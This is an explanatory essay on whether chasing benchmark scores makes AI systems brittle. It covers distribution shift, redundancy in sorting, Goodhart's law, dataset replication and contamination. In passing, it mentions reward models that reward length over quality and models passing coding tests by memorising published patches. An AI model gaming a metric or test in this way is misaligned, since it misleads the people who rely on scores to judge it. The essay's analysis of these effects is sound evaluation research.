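# Benchmark performance and robustness in AI development: whether higher scores make systems brittle, and what redundancy costs

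## Benchmarks, distribution shift and redundancy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that artificial intelligence researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or images to classify, and the rule may count exact matches with an answer key or programs that pass automatic tests. Scores are easy to compute and rank, so developers rely on them for many decisions. Some critics think this reliance produces systems that do well on the test but fail when conditions change, much as a supply chain without spare stock fails in a crisis. Judging that claim requires terms from machine learning and from the older study of computers that keep working when a part fails.

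### From tasks to a score, and from a score to a decision

Camelyon17-WILDS, a medical imaging benchmark, is a convenient example. The model sees a square of 96 by 96 pixels from a microscope slide of lymph node tissue and has to decide whether it contains tumour. A square counts as positive if pathologists marked any pixel in its central 32 by 32 region as tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals, a test set of 33,560 other squares from the same 30 slides, and a second test set of 85,054 squares from 10 slides at a different hospital. The score is average accuracy, and half the squares in every set are positive, so guessing scores about 50%.

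In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Shifted accuracy (many papers call it out-of-distribution accuracy) is accuracy on data from a different source or condition, here the new hospital. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or score a model and the data the model is later used on. The first test set comes from the same slides as the training set, so it is about as close to the training data as new data can be.

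Averaging accuracy is a choice, and a model that ranks high under one scoring rule can rank low under another. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tests models on six datasets from WILDS, the suite that includes Camelyon17-WILDS, and uses different rules for different datasets. It reports average accuracy for tissue patches, accuracy on the group where the model does worst for online comments, and accuracy in the worst region for satellite images.

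Developers then use the score to make choices, starting within a single training run. They save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training and usually keep the one that scores best on data held back from training. For the tissue squares, they can hold back data from the three training hospitals or use the 34,904 squares that the benchmark supplies from a fourth, and the two sets may favour different checkpoints. Builders of language models often choose the data mixture (how much code, how much web text) in a similar way, by training small models on several mixtures and scaling up the mixture that scores best. Developers also compare architectures by score. Outside the laboratory, a paper that beats the best published score is easier to publish, and a buyer without time to test ten models consults a leaderboard. At each of these steps, a property that the benchmark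 does not measure does not count in the choice unless someone checks it separately.

### What training on average error guarantees

Training, too, usually works by lowering an average. Given n examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, the training procedure adjusts a model f so as to reduce

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where the loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the examples are many and the model has not merely memorised them, this average comes close to R_P(f), the expected loss on fresh data from the same source P. That is a real guarantee, but it concerns P only. For some other source Q, and a loss between 0 and 1, the general bound is

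$$|R_Q(f)-R_P(f)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. When no input from Q could have come from P, the distance is 1, and the bound allows any error rate from 0 to 100%. Slides from a scanner with different colours come close to that case. Models often perform much better on Q than the bound guarantees, but that is because the sources are similar in some way or because of the model's design, not because the average error was minimised.

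### New inputs, new mixtures, new relations

Different changes in conditions can call for different remedies. In the hospital benchmark, the inputs are new. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the suite, calls this problem domain generalization, in which the test sources do not overlap with the training sources but are typically similar enough to make the problem tractable. According to *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025), the hospitals differ in their patients, tissue preparation, scanners and stains. These differences change how a tumour appears in the image but not what counts as a tumour.

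In what *WILDS* calls subpopulation shift, every group in the later data was already present in training and only the proportions change. Its example is a collection of online comments in which some demographic groups form a small minority. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of comments are about group A and 5% are about group B, and that a model gets 2% of the comments about group A wrong and 40% of those about group B. The average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If the same model moves to a website where the groups are equal in size, the average error becomes 21%. Because an average can hide a high error on a small group, researchers who expect the proportions to change try to minimise the maximum error over groups.

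The relation between a cue and the answer can also change. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) gives the example of an insurer who takes attendance at a driving class as a sign that a driver is averse to risk. The insurer then offers class-takers a discount, and risk-seeking drivers enrol to get it. If 80 of every 100 class-takers were cautious before the discount and 50 are cautious after it, a rule that treats all class-takers as cautious goes from 20 errors per 100 to 50. Unlike an unfamiliar stain, which is visible in the image, this change does not show in the drivers' records, so the insurer may learn of it only when the claims come in.

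Robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated change of conditions, and brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small or ordinary change. A model that copes with new stains may do badly on a new mixture of patients, so a claim of robustness can't be checked unless it names the change. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a preprint, tries to turn this into a theorem. Given a set of tasks, a tolerated loss of performance and a share δ of tasks that may exceed that loss, a single permitted change that breaks the tolerance refutes the claim of robustness. The printed proof wrongly counts any positive share of failing tasks as a refutation, when the share must be larger than δ. The corollary that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies both the tasks and the permitted changes still holds after this correction.

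Even when the change being tested is fixed, a robustness score depends on how often a system must succeed to count as robust. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tampers with a language model's written reasoning partway through a problem and then samples eight continuations. It uses three thresholds for counting the model as robust on that problem: at least one continuation reaches the right answer, at least five do, or all eight do. A model that recovers in 80% of continuations, independently each time, would meet the lowest threshold almost always, the middle one 94% of the time and the highest 17% of the time.

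### Ackley's deck of cards

Efficiency is performance on the expected task per unit of resources used. Redundancy is capacity that a system does not need under expected conditions but that can take over when something fails. In *Beyond efficiency*, an essay for the *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist David Ackley (2013) demonstrated the trade-off between the two with a small experiment. He sorted a shuffled deck of 52 cards with three standard algorithms, each relying on a component that compared pairs of cards and reported their order. The component gave a random answer on 10% of comparisons. Ackley scored the result by adding up each card's distance from its proper place. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a reversed deck 1,352, and a deck in random order 901 on average.

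Merge sort splits the deck in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the lower of the two front cards. Quick sort picks one card, sends lower cards to one side and higher cards to the other, and repeats this within each side. Bubble sort runs through the deck comparing neighbours, swaps any pair that is out of order, and then runs through again. Programmers regard it as a beginner's mistake, because its running time grows with the square of the length of the list.

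Ackley showed the averages over 1,000 shuffles in a bar chart, without printing the values. Kyle Beechly (2025) repeated the test and gave numbers in *tensort*, the documentation of a software library for sorting. Both also tried a worse component, which had the added fault of repeating its previous answer half the time.

| Algorithm | Random answers (Beechly) | Random and sticky (Ackley) | Random and sticky (Beechly) |
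|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sort | 202 | over 550 | – |
| Merge sort | 201 | over 650 | 747 |
| Bubble sort | 4 | nearly 90 | 97 |

The gap comes from how far one wrong answer can move a card and whether the sort later corrects it. Suppose the cards are numbered 1 to 52, and merge sort is joining two halves whose front cards are 2 and 40. If the component reports that 40 is lower, merge sort lays down the 40 and never checks that choice again. The 40 ends up ahead of every lower card still waiting in the other half, perhaps twenty places from its correct position. Quick sort has a similar weakness, since a card put on the wrong side of the dividing card stays there. In bubble sort, a wrong answer swaps two neighbours, which adds at most 2 to the score, and the next pass will usually compare the same two cards again and correct their order. Most of the errors that remain uncorrected come from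 the last pass. That pass has 51 comparisons, and a random answer is wrong a third to a half of the time, so about two pairs should finish the sort in the wrong order. At 2 points each, they would account for most of the 4 points that Beechly measured.

This redundancy requires many extra comparisons. Ackley's version of bubble sort always makes 52 passes of 51 comparisons, 2,652 in all, although a deck has only 1,326 different pairs. Merge sort needs at most 249. When the component works, the extra comparisons are wasted, and the waste grows with the size of the task. On a list of 2,048 items, Beechly's bubble sort took 67 seconds and merge sort took less than 0.003 seconds.

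Slowness does not by itself make a method robust. In an earlier, similar comparison, *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) found insertion sort both slow and inaccurate, since one faulty comparison can upset the ranking of all the other elements. Merge sort was a good compromise, and a round-robin tournament, in which every item is compared with every other, was the most accurate. Unlike Ackley, the researchers added noise to the values before each comparison, so mistakes fell mostly on items of nearly equal value, where a mistake does little harm. That probably explains why merge sort looks so much better in their study than in Ackley's.

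A sharper objection comes from the Entropic Thoughts blog. *Bubble Sort Is Not Robust Either* credits bubble sort's success to the final check that the deck is in order, and reports that insertion sort with the same check scored 0.16 against bubble sort's 1.84. The post's appendix acknowledges that Ackley's bubble sort has no such check and runs all its passes. When one comparison in ten is wrong, a correctly sorted deck passes all 51 comparisons in the check only about once in 215 tries, so the checked version goes over the deck hundreds of times before it stops, and its accuracy also comes from repetition.

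An error measure deserves as much suspicion as a benchmark's scoring rule. In *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms*, Jones and Ackley (2014) found that the choice between plausible error measures can change which comparisons matter most, and therefore where a designer should put limited spare effort.

### Spares that fail together

Redundancy can take fewer comparisons than bubble sort uses. Ackley found that quick sort and merge sort become competitive if they make each comparison six times and take the most common answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, independently of one another, a vote of six is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, and merge sort's 249 comparisons rise to 1,494, still well short of bubble sort's 2,652. Ackley nevertheless dismissed the repair as a "cheap hack" fitted to one kind of fault, and the results with the sticky component supported him. A stuck component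 can give the same wrong answer six times in a row, and the six-vote versions of both algorithms scored over 250, worse than bubble sort's score of nearly 90.

In the extreme case, the component gives the same wrong answer about a given pair every time it is asked. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which perfect sorting is impossible. Errors on different pairs are still independent, so comparing a card with many others helps to locate it. The algorithm adds cards in batches, estimates each card's rank from such comparisons, and makes local corrections to the sequence after every batch. When fewer than a quarter of comparisons are wrong, its running time grows only as fast as that of ordinary merge sort, and no algorithm can reduce the remaining errors by more than a constant factor. Tolerating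 faults therefore need not take as long as bubble sort, provided that the extra comparisons are between different pairs.

Components are diverse, in this sense, if they differ in ways that keep them from all failing on the same inputs. Beechly deliberately built diversity into a sorter that sorts cards in groups of three by two methods with different logic, accepts the result if they agree, and uses a third method if they do not. With the randomly faulty component, bubble sort put three cards in the right order 94.1% of the time and the other method, Rotationsort, 95.3%. If they err independently, they agree on a wrong order in only about 0.13% of cases. Two copies of bubble sort with identical faults would agree on a wrong order in 5.9% of cases, and comparing their results would not detect any errors because they would always agree. The best version of the sorter scored 1 on the deck of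 cards, better than bubble sort's 4, but with the sticky component a version of it scored 292, worse than bubble sort's 97. The methods use different logic but share the component that compares cards, and diversity in one part of a system does not protect against a fault in a part that everything else uses.

Copies of a trained model all make the same mistakes, much as Geissmann and colleagues' comparator repeats its own. A hospital that runs its tumour detector on two servers has a spare if a disk fails. But if the laboratory changes its stain, the second server doesn't help, because both copies misread the same slides. The hospital would need a second detector that errs on different slides, and even detectors from different makers may still share more mistakes than would be expected from their error rates alone.

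## Setting out the argument and what would count for it

The argument that high scores make systems brittle has several premises:

1. Developers choose models, data and research directions largely by benchmark score.
2. A score can rise through ability that carries over to other conditions or through gains specific to the benchmark. Choosing by score rewards both.
3. Data, computing power and researchers' time are limited, so the pursuit of benchmark-specific gains uses up something that would have helped under other conditions.
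4. People use the system in conditions that differ from those of the benchmark.
5. Therefore a system chosen for its high score will often do worse in use than a lower-scoring alternative would have done.

Few people would deny that developers choose systems by score or that conditions change. The dispute is mostly about premise 3. Without it, the other premises support only the weaker conclusion that a system will do less well in use than its score suggests. That is a reason to discount high scores, but not to prefer a lower-scoring system.

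### Efficiency and resilience

In its broad form, the argument extends beyond machine learning. In March 2020, as COVID-19 was slowing the world economy, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2020), in *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, borrowed a distinction from the newspaper columnist William Galston. Efficiency comes from adapting as well as possible to an existing environment, while resilience is the ability to adapt when something disrupts that environment. Vardi complained that computer scientists learn to analyse algorithms only by the time and storage they need. In one of his examples, site owners learned to arrange links to suit PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the number and quality of links to them.

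A year later, Vardi's *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience* (2021) added the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing had put more efficient engines on an old design, which made the aircraft less stable. To compensate, it relied on a flight-control algorithm that took its data from a single sensor. In two crashes, the sensor failed and the algorithm put the aircraft into a dive to recover from a stall that was not happening.

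Cases like this show that a system can fail because someone chose not to pay for a spare part. They are weak evidence about how often efficiency leads to such failures, because Vardi picked them after the disasters and did not count the efficient systems that came through a crisis or the expensive ones that failed. "Efficiency" in his essays also differs from a benchmark score. A developer who raises a score by spending ten times as much on training has not made the system more efficient. According to George Mason University's (2025) announcement of a talk he gave that December, Vardi now raises "serious questions" about the goal of AI research, but there the efficiency he has in mind is saving human labour.

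One of his analogies does fit benchmarks well. Nearly all animals reproduce sexually, yet computer searches that imitate sexual reproduction generally find worse solutions than searches that make small changes to a single candidate. Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou argued that this is because sex favours genes that work well alongside many different genes, which makes a species more adaptable. If they are right, the danger comes from selecting under one narrow set of conditions, and selecting under varied conditions could reduce it.

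### A forest tuned to its sparks

*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle, describes how tuning could cause fragility. It models a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each either empty or occupied by a tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if there is a tree in it, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average density of trees left afterwards. Sparks are more likely in some places than in others, and a designer who knows where can leave lines of empty cells as firebreaks. One of Carlson and Doyle's procedures adds trees one at a time, always in the cell that most increases the expected yield. It reaches yields above 0.9, well above the best that random planting achieves.

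The firebreaks are concentrated where sparks are common, which leaves large unbroken patches of trees where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle call this state highly optimized tolerance. The forest withstands the sparks it was designed for, but one tree in the wrong place lets fire through a firebreak, and a change in where sparks fall can be disastrous.

A later solution of the model gives the size of the effect. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) treated the forest as a continuous area and found that, in two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, where p is the probability of a spark per unit of area. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that sparks are 64 times as likely in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. Eastern patches should then be 16 times as large as western ones. If a western patch has an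 area of 1, the average fire burns (64 × 1 + 1 × 16)/65 = 1.23. If the same total length of firebreak were used to make equal patches, each patch would have an area of 2.56 and the average fire would burn 2.56, so tuning roughly halves the expected damage. If sparks then become equally common in both halves, the average fire burns (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 in the tuned forest and still 2.56 in the untuned one.

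The reversal depends on the total length of firebreak being fixed, so that every metre used to protect the west is unavailable in the east. This is a pure case of premise 3. Trained models may not work this way. A tumour detector that learns the shape of cell nuclei from one hospital's slides can use the same knowledge at another hospital. Carlson and Doyle themselves say that their model does not realistically represent any specific system.

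### Goodhart's law

Support for premise 2 comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the best-known version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

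The saying covers several mechanisms. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a list of four by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the mildest, which they call regressional, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone: height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. In the extremal case, a relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. In the causal case, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers in place of human raters. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then makes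 them longer but no better. In the adversarial case, someone games the measure, as site owners did with PageRank.

Pursuing a score can lead to disappointing results without doing harm, though Goodhart's law is often cited as if it showed harm. In the basketball example, a team of the tallest candidates will be worse than their heights suggested, but probably still better than a team picked at random.

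### Three claims about a gain

People who say that a benchmark gain is hollow may mean that it is not real, that it is real but does not transfer, or that it has made the system less robust. Suppose a hospital is considering replacing a tumour detector that scores 90% with one that scores 94%. The table gives invented accuracies for each possibility and for the case in which nothing is wrong.

| | Benchmark test set | Fresh slides, same hospitals | Slides from a new hospital |
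|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| New detector, if the gain is not real | 94% | 90% | 80% |
| New detector, if the gain does not transfer | 94% | 94% | 80% |
| New detector, if the gain lowers robustness | 94% | 94% | 76% |
| New detector, if the gain transfers fully | 94% | 94% | 84% |

A gain that is not real disappears on new questions of the same kind. It may have come from luck, from choosing among many versions on the same test set, or from contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data. To detect such a gain, a tester needs new questions from the same source, and enough of them to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. Slides from a new hospital would not be a suitable test, because a low score on them could equally mean that a real gain failed to transfer.

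A gain that does not transfer holds up on the fresh slides but disappears at the new hospital. To show this, the tester needs data from the changed conditions, and the finding applies only to the change tested. The gain is still worth having for a hospital that will use the detector only on slides like those in the benchmark.

Showing that the gain lowers robustness takes more evidence. In the third row, the new detector does exactly as well as the old one at the new hospital, though a critic might call it more brittle because the drop from familiar to unfamiliar slides grows from 10 points to 14. The argument's conclusion, that a lower-scoring alternative would have done better, holds only if performance at the new hospital actually falls, as in the fourth row. Even a fall does not show that pursuing the score caused it, since the two detectors may also differ in size, design and training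 data. To isolate the cause, the tester has to compare versions that differ only in the step that raised the score.

### When selection shrinks a gain and when it reverses it

A small model shows when choosing by score should merely disappoint and when it should do harm. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for real systems. Suppose each candidate's score is S = C + G, where C is ability that transfers and G is benchmark-specific gain. The chooser sees only S. For each point by which one candidate's score exceeds another's, the transferable lead to expect is

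$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(C)+\mathrm{cov}(C,G)}{\mathrm{var}(C)+\mathrm{var}(G)+2\,\mathrm{cov}(C,G)}$$

The variances measure how widely the candidates differ in C and in G. The covariance is positive if candidates with high C tend to have high G, and negative if they tend to have low G. The formula gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts C from S. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same ratio for when C and G follow normal distributions and the chooser keeps only scores above a very high threshold.

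| Variance of C | Variance of G | Covariance | Expected lead in C from a 4-point lead in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | −6 | −1 |

When C and G are unrelated, the lead shrinks but never changes sign. If C has a variance of 9 and G has a variance of 3, three quarters of the lead transfers, so a 4-point lead predicts a 3-point one. This is the basketball case, and *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because anyone who knows the variances can correct for it.

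A reversal requires the numerator to be negative, so the covariance must be negative and larger in size than the variance of C. This is possible only if benchmark-specific gain (G) varies more across candidates than ability (C) does, and the two must also compete strongly. With variances of 4 for C and 16 for G and a covariance of −6, the fraction is −2/8, and a 4-point lead predicts a loss of 1 point. Weak competition does not cause a reversal, and in the second row it raises the transferable lead, because an able candidate tends to have a low G and so needs more ability to reach a given score.

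The rule can fail when G is occasionally very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if benchmark-specific gains follow a power law with a thicker tail than ability has, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower ability, even though C and G are independent. If one candidate in a hundred trained on the test answers and gained 30 points, for example, those candidates would fill the top of the table with about average ability, and the honest candidates just below them would be better. As a rough rule for thick tails, they suggest that when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. But if C and G are independent, the candidates above any cut-off are still on average at least as able as the whole pool. Choosing by score can be worse than choosing at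 random only if higher G tends to come with lower C.

Whether C and G compete depends on which candidates we compare. A rich laboratory can pay for both a more capable model and more practice on benchmark-style questions, so C and G may rise together across laboratories. Inside one laboratory with a fixed budget, computing time used for practice questions can't be used for anything else, so the covariance may be negative. A survey of published models could therefore show no competition even if every developer faced it.

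### Waste and the frontier

The main objection to premise 3 is that a system may still have waste to cut. Made of Bugs' *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, an essay on a software engineering blog, defends the trade-off but concedes this. A server that runs near 100% of its capacity cannot absorb a burst of traffic, so spare capacity is worth paying for. But if an engineer fixes wasteful code, the same server needs less of its capacity for its usual work and has more left for a burst. Economists call the limit of such improvements the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. A developer whose system is inside the frontier can improve both efficiency and resilience. For instance, a sorting algorithm can be faster than bubble sort and tolerate faulty comparisons equally well.

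More data or a larger model can also move the frontier outwards. In many comparisons of image classifiers, the models with higher scores also have higher shifted accuracy. This is strong evidence against a general rule that higher scores mean worse performance under shift. It leaves premise 3 open, because the better models often had more data or computing power, whereas the premise assumes those are fixed. A direct test would hold data, computing power and model size constant, tune a series of models progressively harder for the benchmark, and measure each on shifted data. If shifted accuracy starts to fall while the score keeps rising, premise 3 holds from that point. As long as both are rising, the models are still inside the frontier.

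*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that a trade-off exists in networks with linear dynamics, where each node's next state is a weighted sum of current states. Such a network cannot be both as robust as possible to changes in its weights and as good as possible at responding to signals. Modern neural networks are not linear, so the result does not settle whether they face the same trade-off.

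Where a trade-off does exist, giving up a little performance may make a system much more robust. Newman and colleagues redesigned the forest for an owner who cares more about avoiding large fires than about the average harvest. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with one degree of risk aversion and to 0.888 with a stronger one, and fires that destroy the whole forest became impossible. They only conjectured that such a design would also cope better with a change in where sparks fall. The two-part forest described earlier supports that conjecture. If its eastern patches are 9 times as large as the western ones instead of 16 times, with the same length of firebreak, the average fire under the expected sparks grows by 4%, from 1.23 to 1.28. After the sparks even out, the average fire is a third smaller than in the original design, at 5.7 instead of 8.5.

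This is because yield is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small step away barely lowers yield but sharply reduces the damage from changed sparks. If benchmark scores behave similarly, the last fraction of a point is the part of a gain least likely to be worth the added brittleness. Made of Bugs reports the same tendency in software, where the trade-off gets worse the further engineers optimise.

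Premise 3 could also hold for a whole field even if it fails for each system in it. Loi and van der Plas (2020), in *A blindspot of AI ethics*, worry about a society in which most organisations follow predictions that minimise error. In one of their imagined cases, Alexander Fleming works only on the question that software rates likeliest to yield a prestigious paper, has his bench tidied, and never discovers penicillin. The examples are all hypothetical, so they show only that such a loss is possible. But tests on a single model could not detect it. Every model in use might do well on shifted data while the field abandoned the approaches it would need if all those models failed on the same inputs. To find evidence of this, researchers would have to compare the errors of different models and count the lines of research that people still work on.

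## Checking a gain on fresh questions of the same kind

To check whether a gain on a benchmark is real, a tester builds a new version of the test from the same source of material, with the same instructions to the people who write or label the questions and the same rules for throwing out bad ones. The tester then runs the old and new models on both versions and compares how far each model's score falls. The old model is needed for comparison because the new version may be harder than the original, which would lower every model's score.

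Suppose each version has 1,000 questions and the two models score as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Original test | Fresh test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| New model | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| New model's lead | 2 points | 1 point | |

The standard error, or typical chance error, of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the new model it is 0.95 points on the original test and 1.13 on the fresh one, which combine to about 1.5 points for the drop. The 5-point drop is more than three times that, and chance alone would produce such a change less than once in 1,000 tries. So the new model really does worse on the fresh questions. But the old model does worse too, and the 1-point difference between their drops is well within what chance could produce. Either the fresh test is harder or both models had benefited about equally from the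 original one.

Both models answered the same fresh questions, so only the questions on which they disagree affect the new model's lead. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the new model is right on 55 and the old one on 45. A fair coin tossed 100 times splits at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The measured lead is 1 point, with a 95% margin of about 2 points either way, so the true lead could be anything from −1 to 3 points. That range includes both no gain and the full 2-point gain on the original test. If the models keep disagreeing on one question in ten, the tester needs about 3,800 fresh questions to reduce the margin to 1 point.

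### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the best-known check of this kind, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image classification tests that researchers had used to develop models for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes how they took new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that the original makers had used, and new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They also copied the labelling instructions. This depends on good records, and *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on the CIFAR-10 half of the project, gives the test's well-documented creation as a reason for choosing it.

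Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
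| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Later models dropped less on the new images than earlier ones did. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have had more false gain and so dropped further. The gains were therefore real, although Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the test could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

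Most of the ImageNet drop seems to come from how the team chose the new images. Crowdworkers had looked at each candidate image and marked whether it showed, say, a goldfish. Recht and colleagues called the share of workers who marked an image its selection frequency. They built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. The models' scores dropped by an average of 11.7 points on the set whose selection frequencies were matched to the original test's, and by 3.2 points on a set of images with selection frequencies of at least 0.7. On a set of the most frequently selected images, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

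*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses coins to explain a flaw in the matching. If you toss every coin ten times from a pile that always lands heads and a pile of fair coins, a few of the fair coins will come up heads every time and seem to match the first pile. In the next ten tosses, those coins will land heads about half the time. Each image's selection frequency likewise came from only about ten workers, and the Flickr pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so a Flickr image's high frequency was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the Flickr images that were supposed to match them. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained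 unexplained.

A drop in one model's score is therefore poor evidence that the model has overfitted the test, even when careful people rebuilt it.

### Contamination and rebuilt arithmetic tests

The image models had mostly learned from a fixed set of training images, but language models learn from text that developers collect from the web. Test questions also circulate there, so a developer can train a model on them by accident. A model contaminated in this way should have a larger drop in score on fresh questions than other models with the same original score. It should also assign an unusually high probability to the exact wording of the old questions.

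Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for both signs. They made a new version of GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, and after matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, the team kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

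They checked more carefully than the ImageNet team whether the new test was harder. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training text predated GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets. These models are the most useful control because they could not have been trained on the GSM8k answers.

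Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorisation, but the squared rank correlation was 0.36, so much of the variation remains unexplained. Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

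It is less clear why the leading models held up. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been capable enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

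Changing the numbers in existing problems takes less work than writing a thousand new ones by hand. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one of their problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The procedure extracts the formula, checks that it gives 72, replaces 48 with 30 and "half" with "a fifth", and computes the new answer, 36. A language model proposes the edits to the text, and ordinary code applies them and checks the result.

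Barker and colleagues altered only problems that GPT-OSS, the strongest of their three models, had solved in the original form. On 732 altered GSM8k problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma 4 74.2%. They report these as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%. That baseline is wrong for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4, since neither had solved all the original problems. Gemma 4 got 1,627 of 2,000 original problems right and GPT-OSS got 115 wrong, so Gemma 4 must have solved between 80% and 86% of those that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems are typical of that group, Gemma 4's drop is 6 to 12 points. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of 1 to 7 points.

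GPT-OSS started from 100% only because the researchers had selected the problems it solved. A model that gets some problems right by luck will miss a few when asked again, even with the same numbers, and the study didn't repeat the original problems for comparison. Some altered problems may also have had wrong answer keys that the automatic checks missed. On two sets of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models scored above 96% after the numbers were changed. The models may be somewhat sensitive to numbers in longer problems, but the results don't show that a quarter of Gemma 4's arithmetic was memorised.

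### Audits of programming tests

For programming tasks, scoring has been as much of a problem as contamination. Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or change request in an open-source project. The model writes a patch, and the project's own tests grade it. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for broken tasks. In February 2026 it stopped supporting the subset's use for judging the strongest models. Ganhotra (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*: some tests rejected correct patches for not using a name that the task never mentioned, others checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for, and models might have seen the public tasks in training.

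*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the set. Correct code can fail these tests, but a model can pass them by remembering the published patch. Near the top of the scale, where most of the sound tasks are already solved, further gains may come more from memory than from skill.

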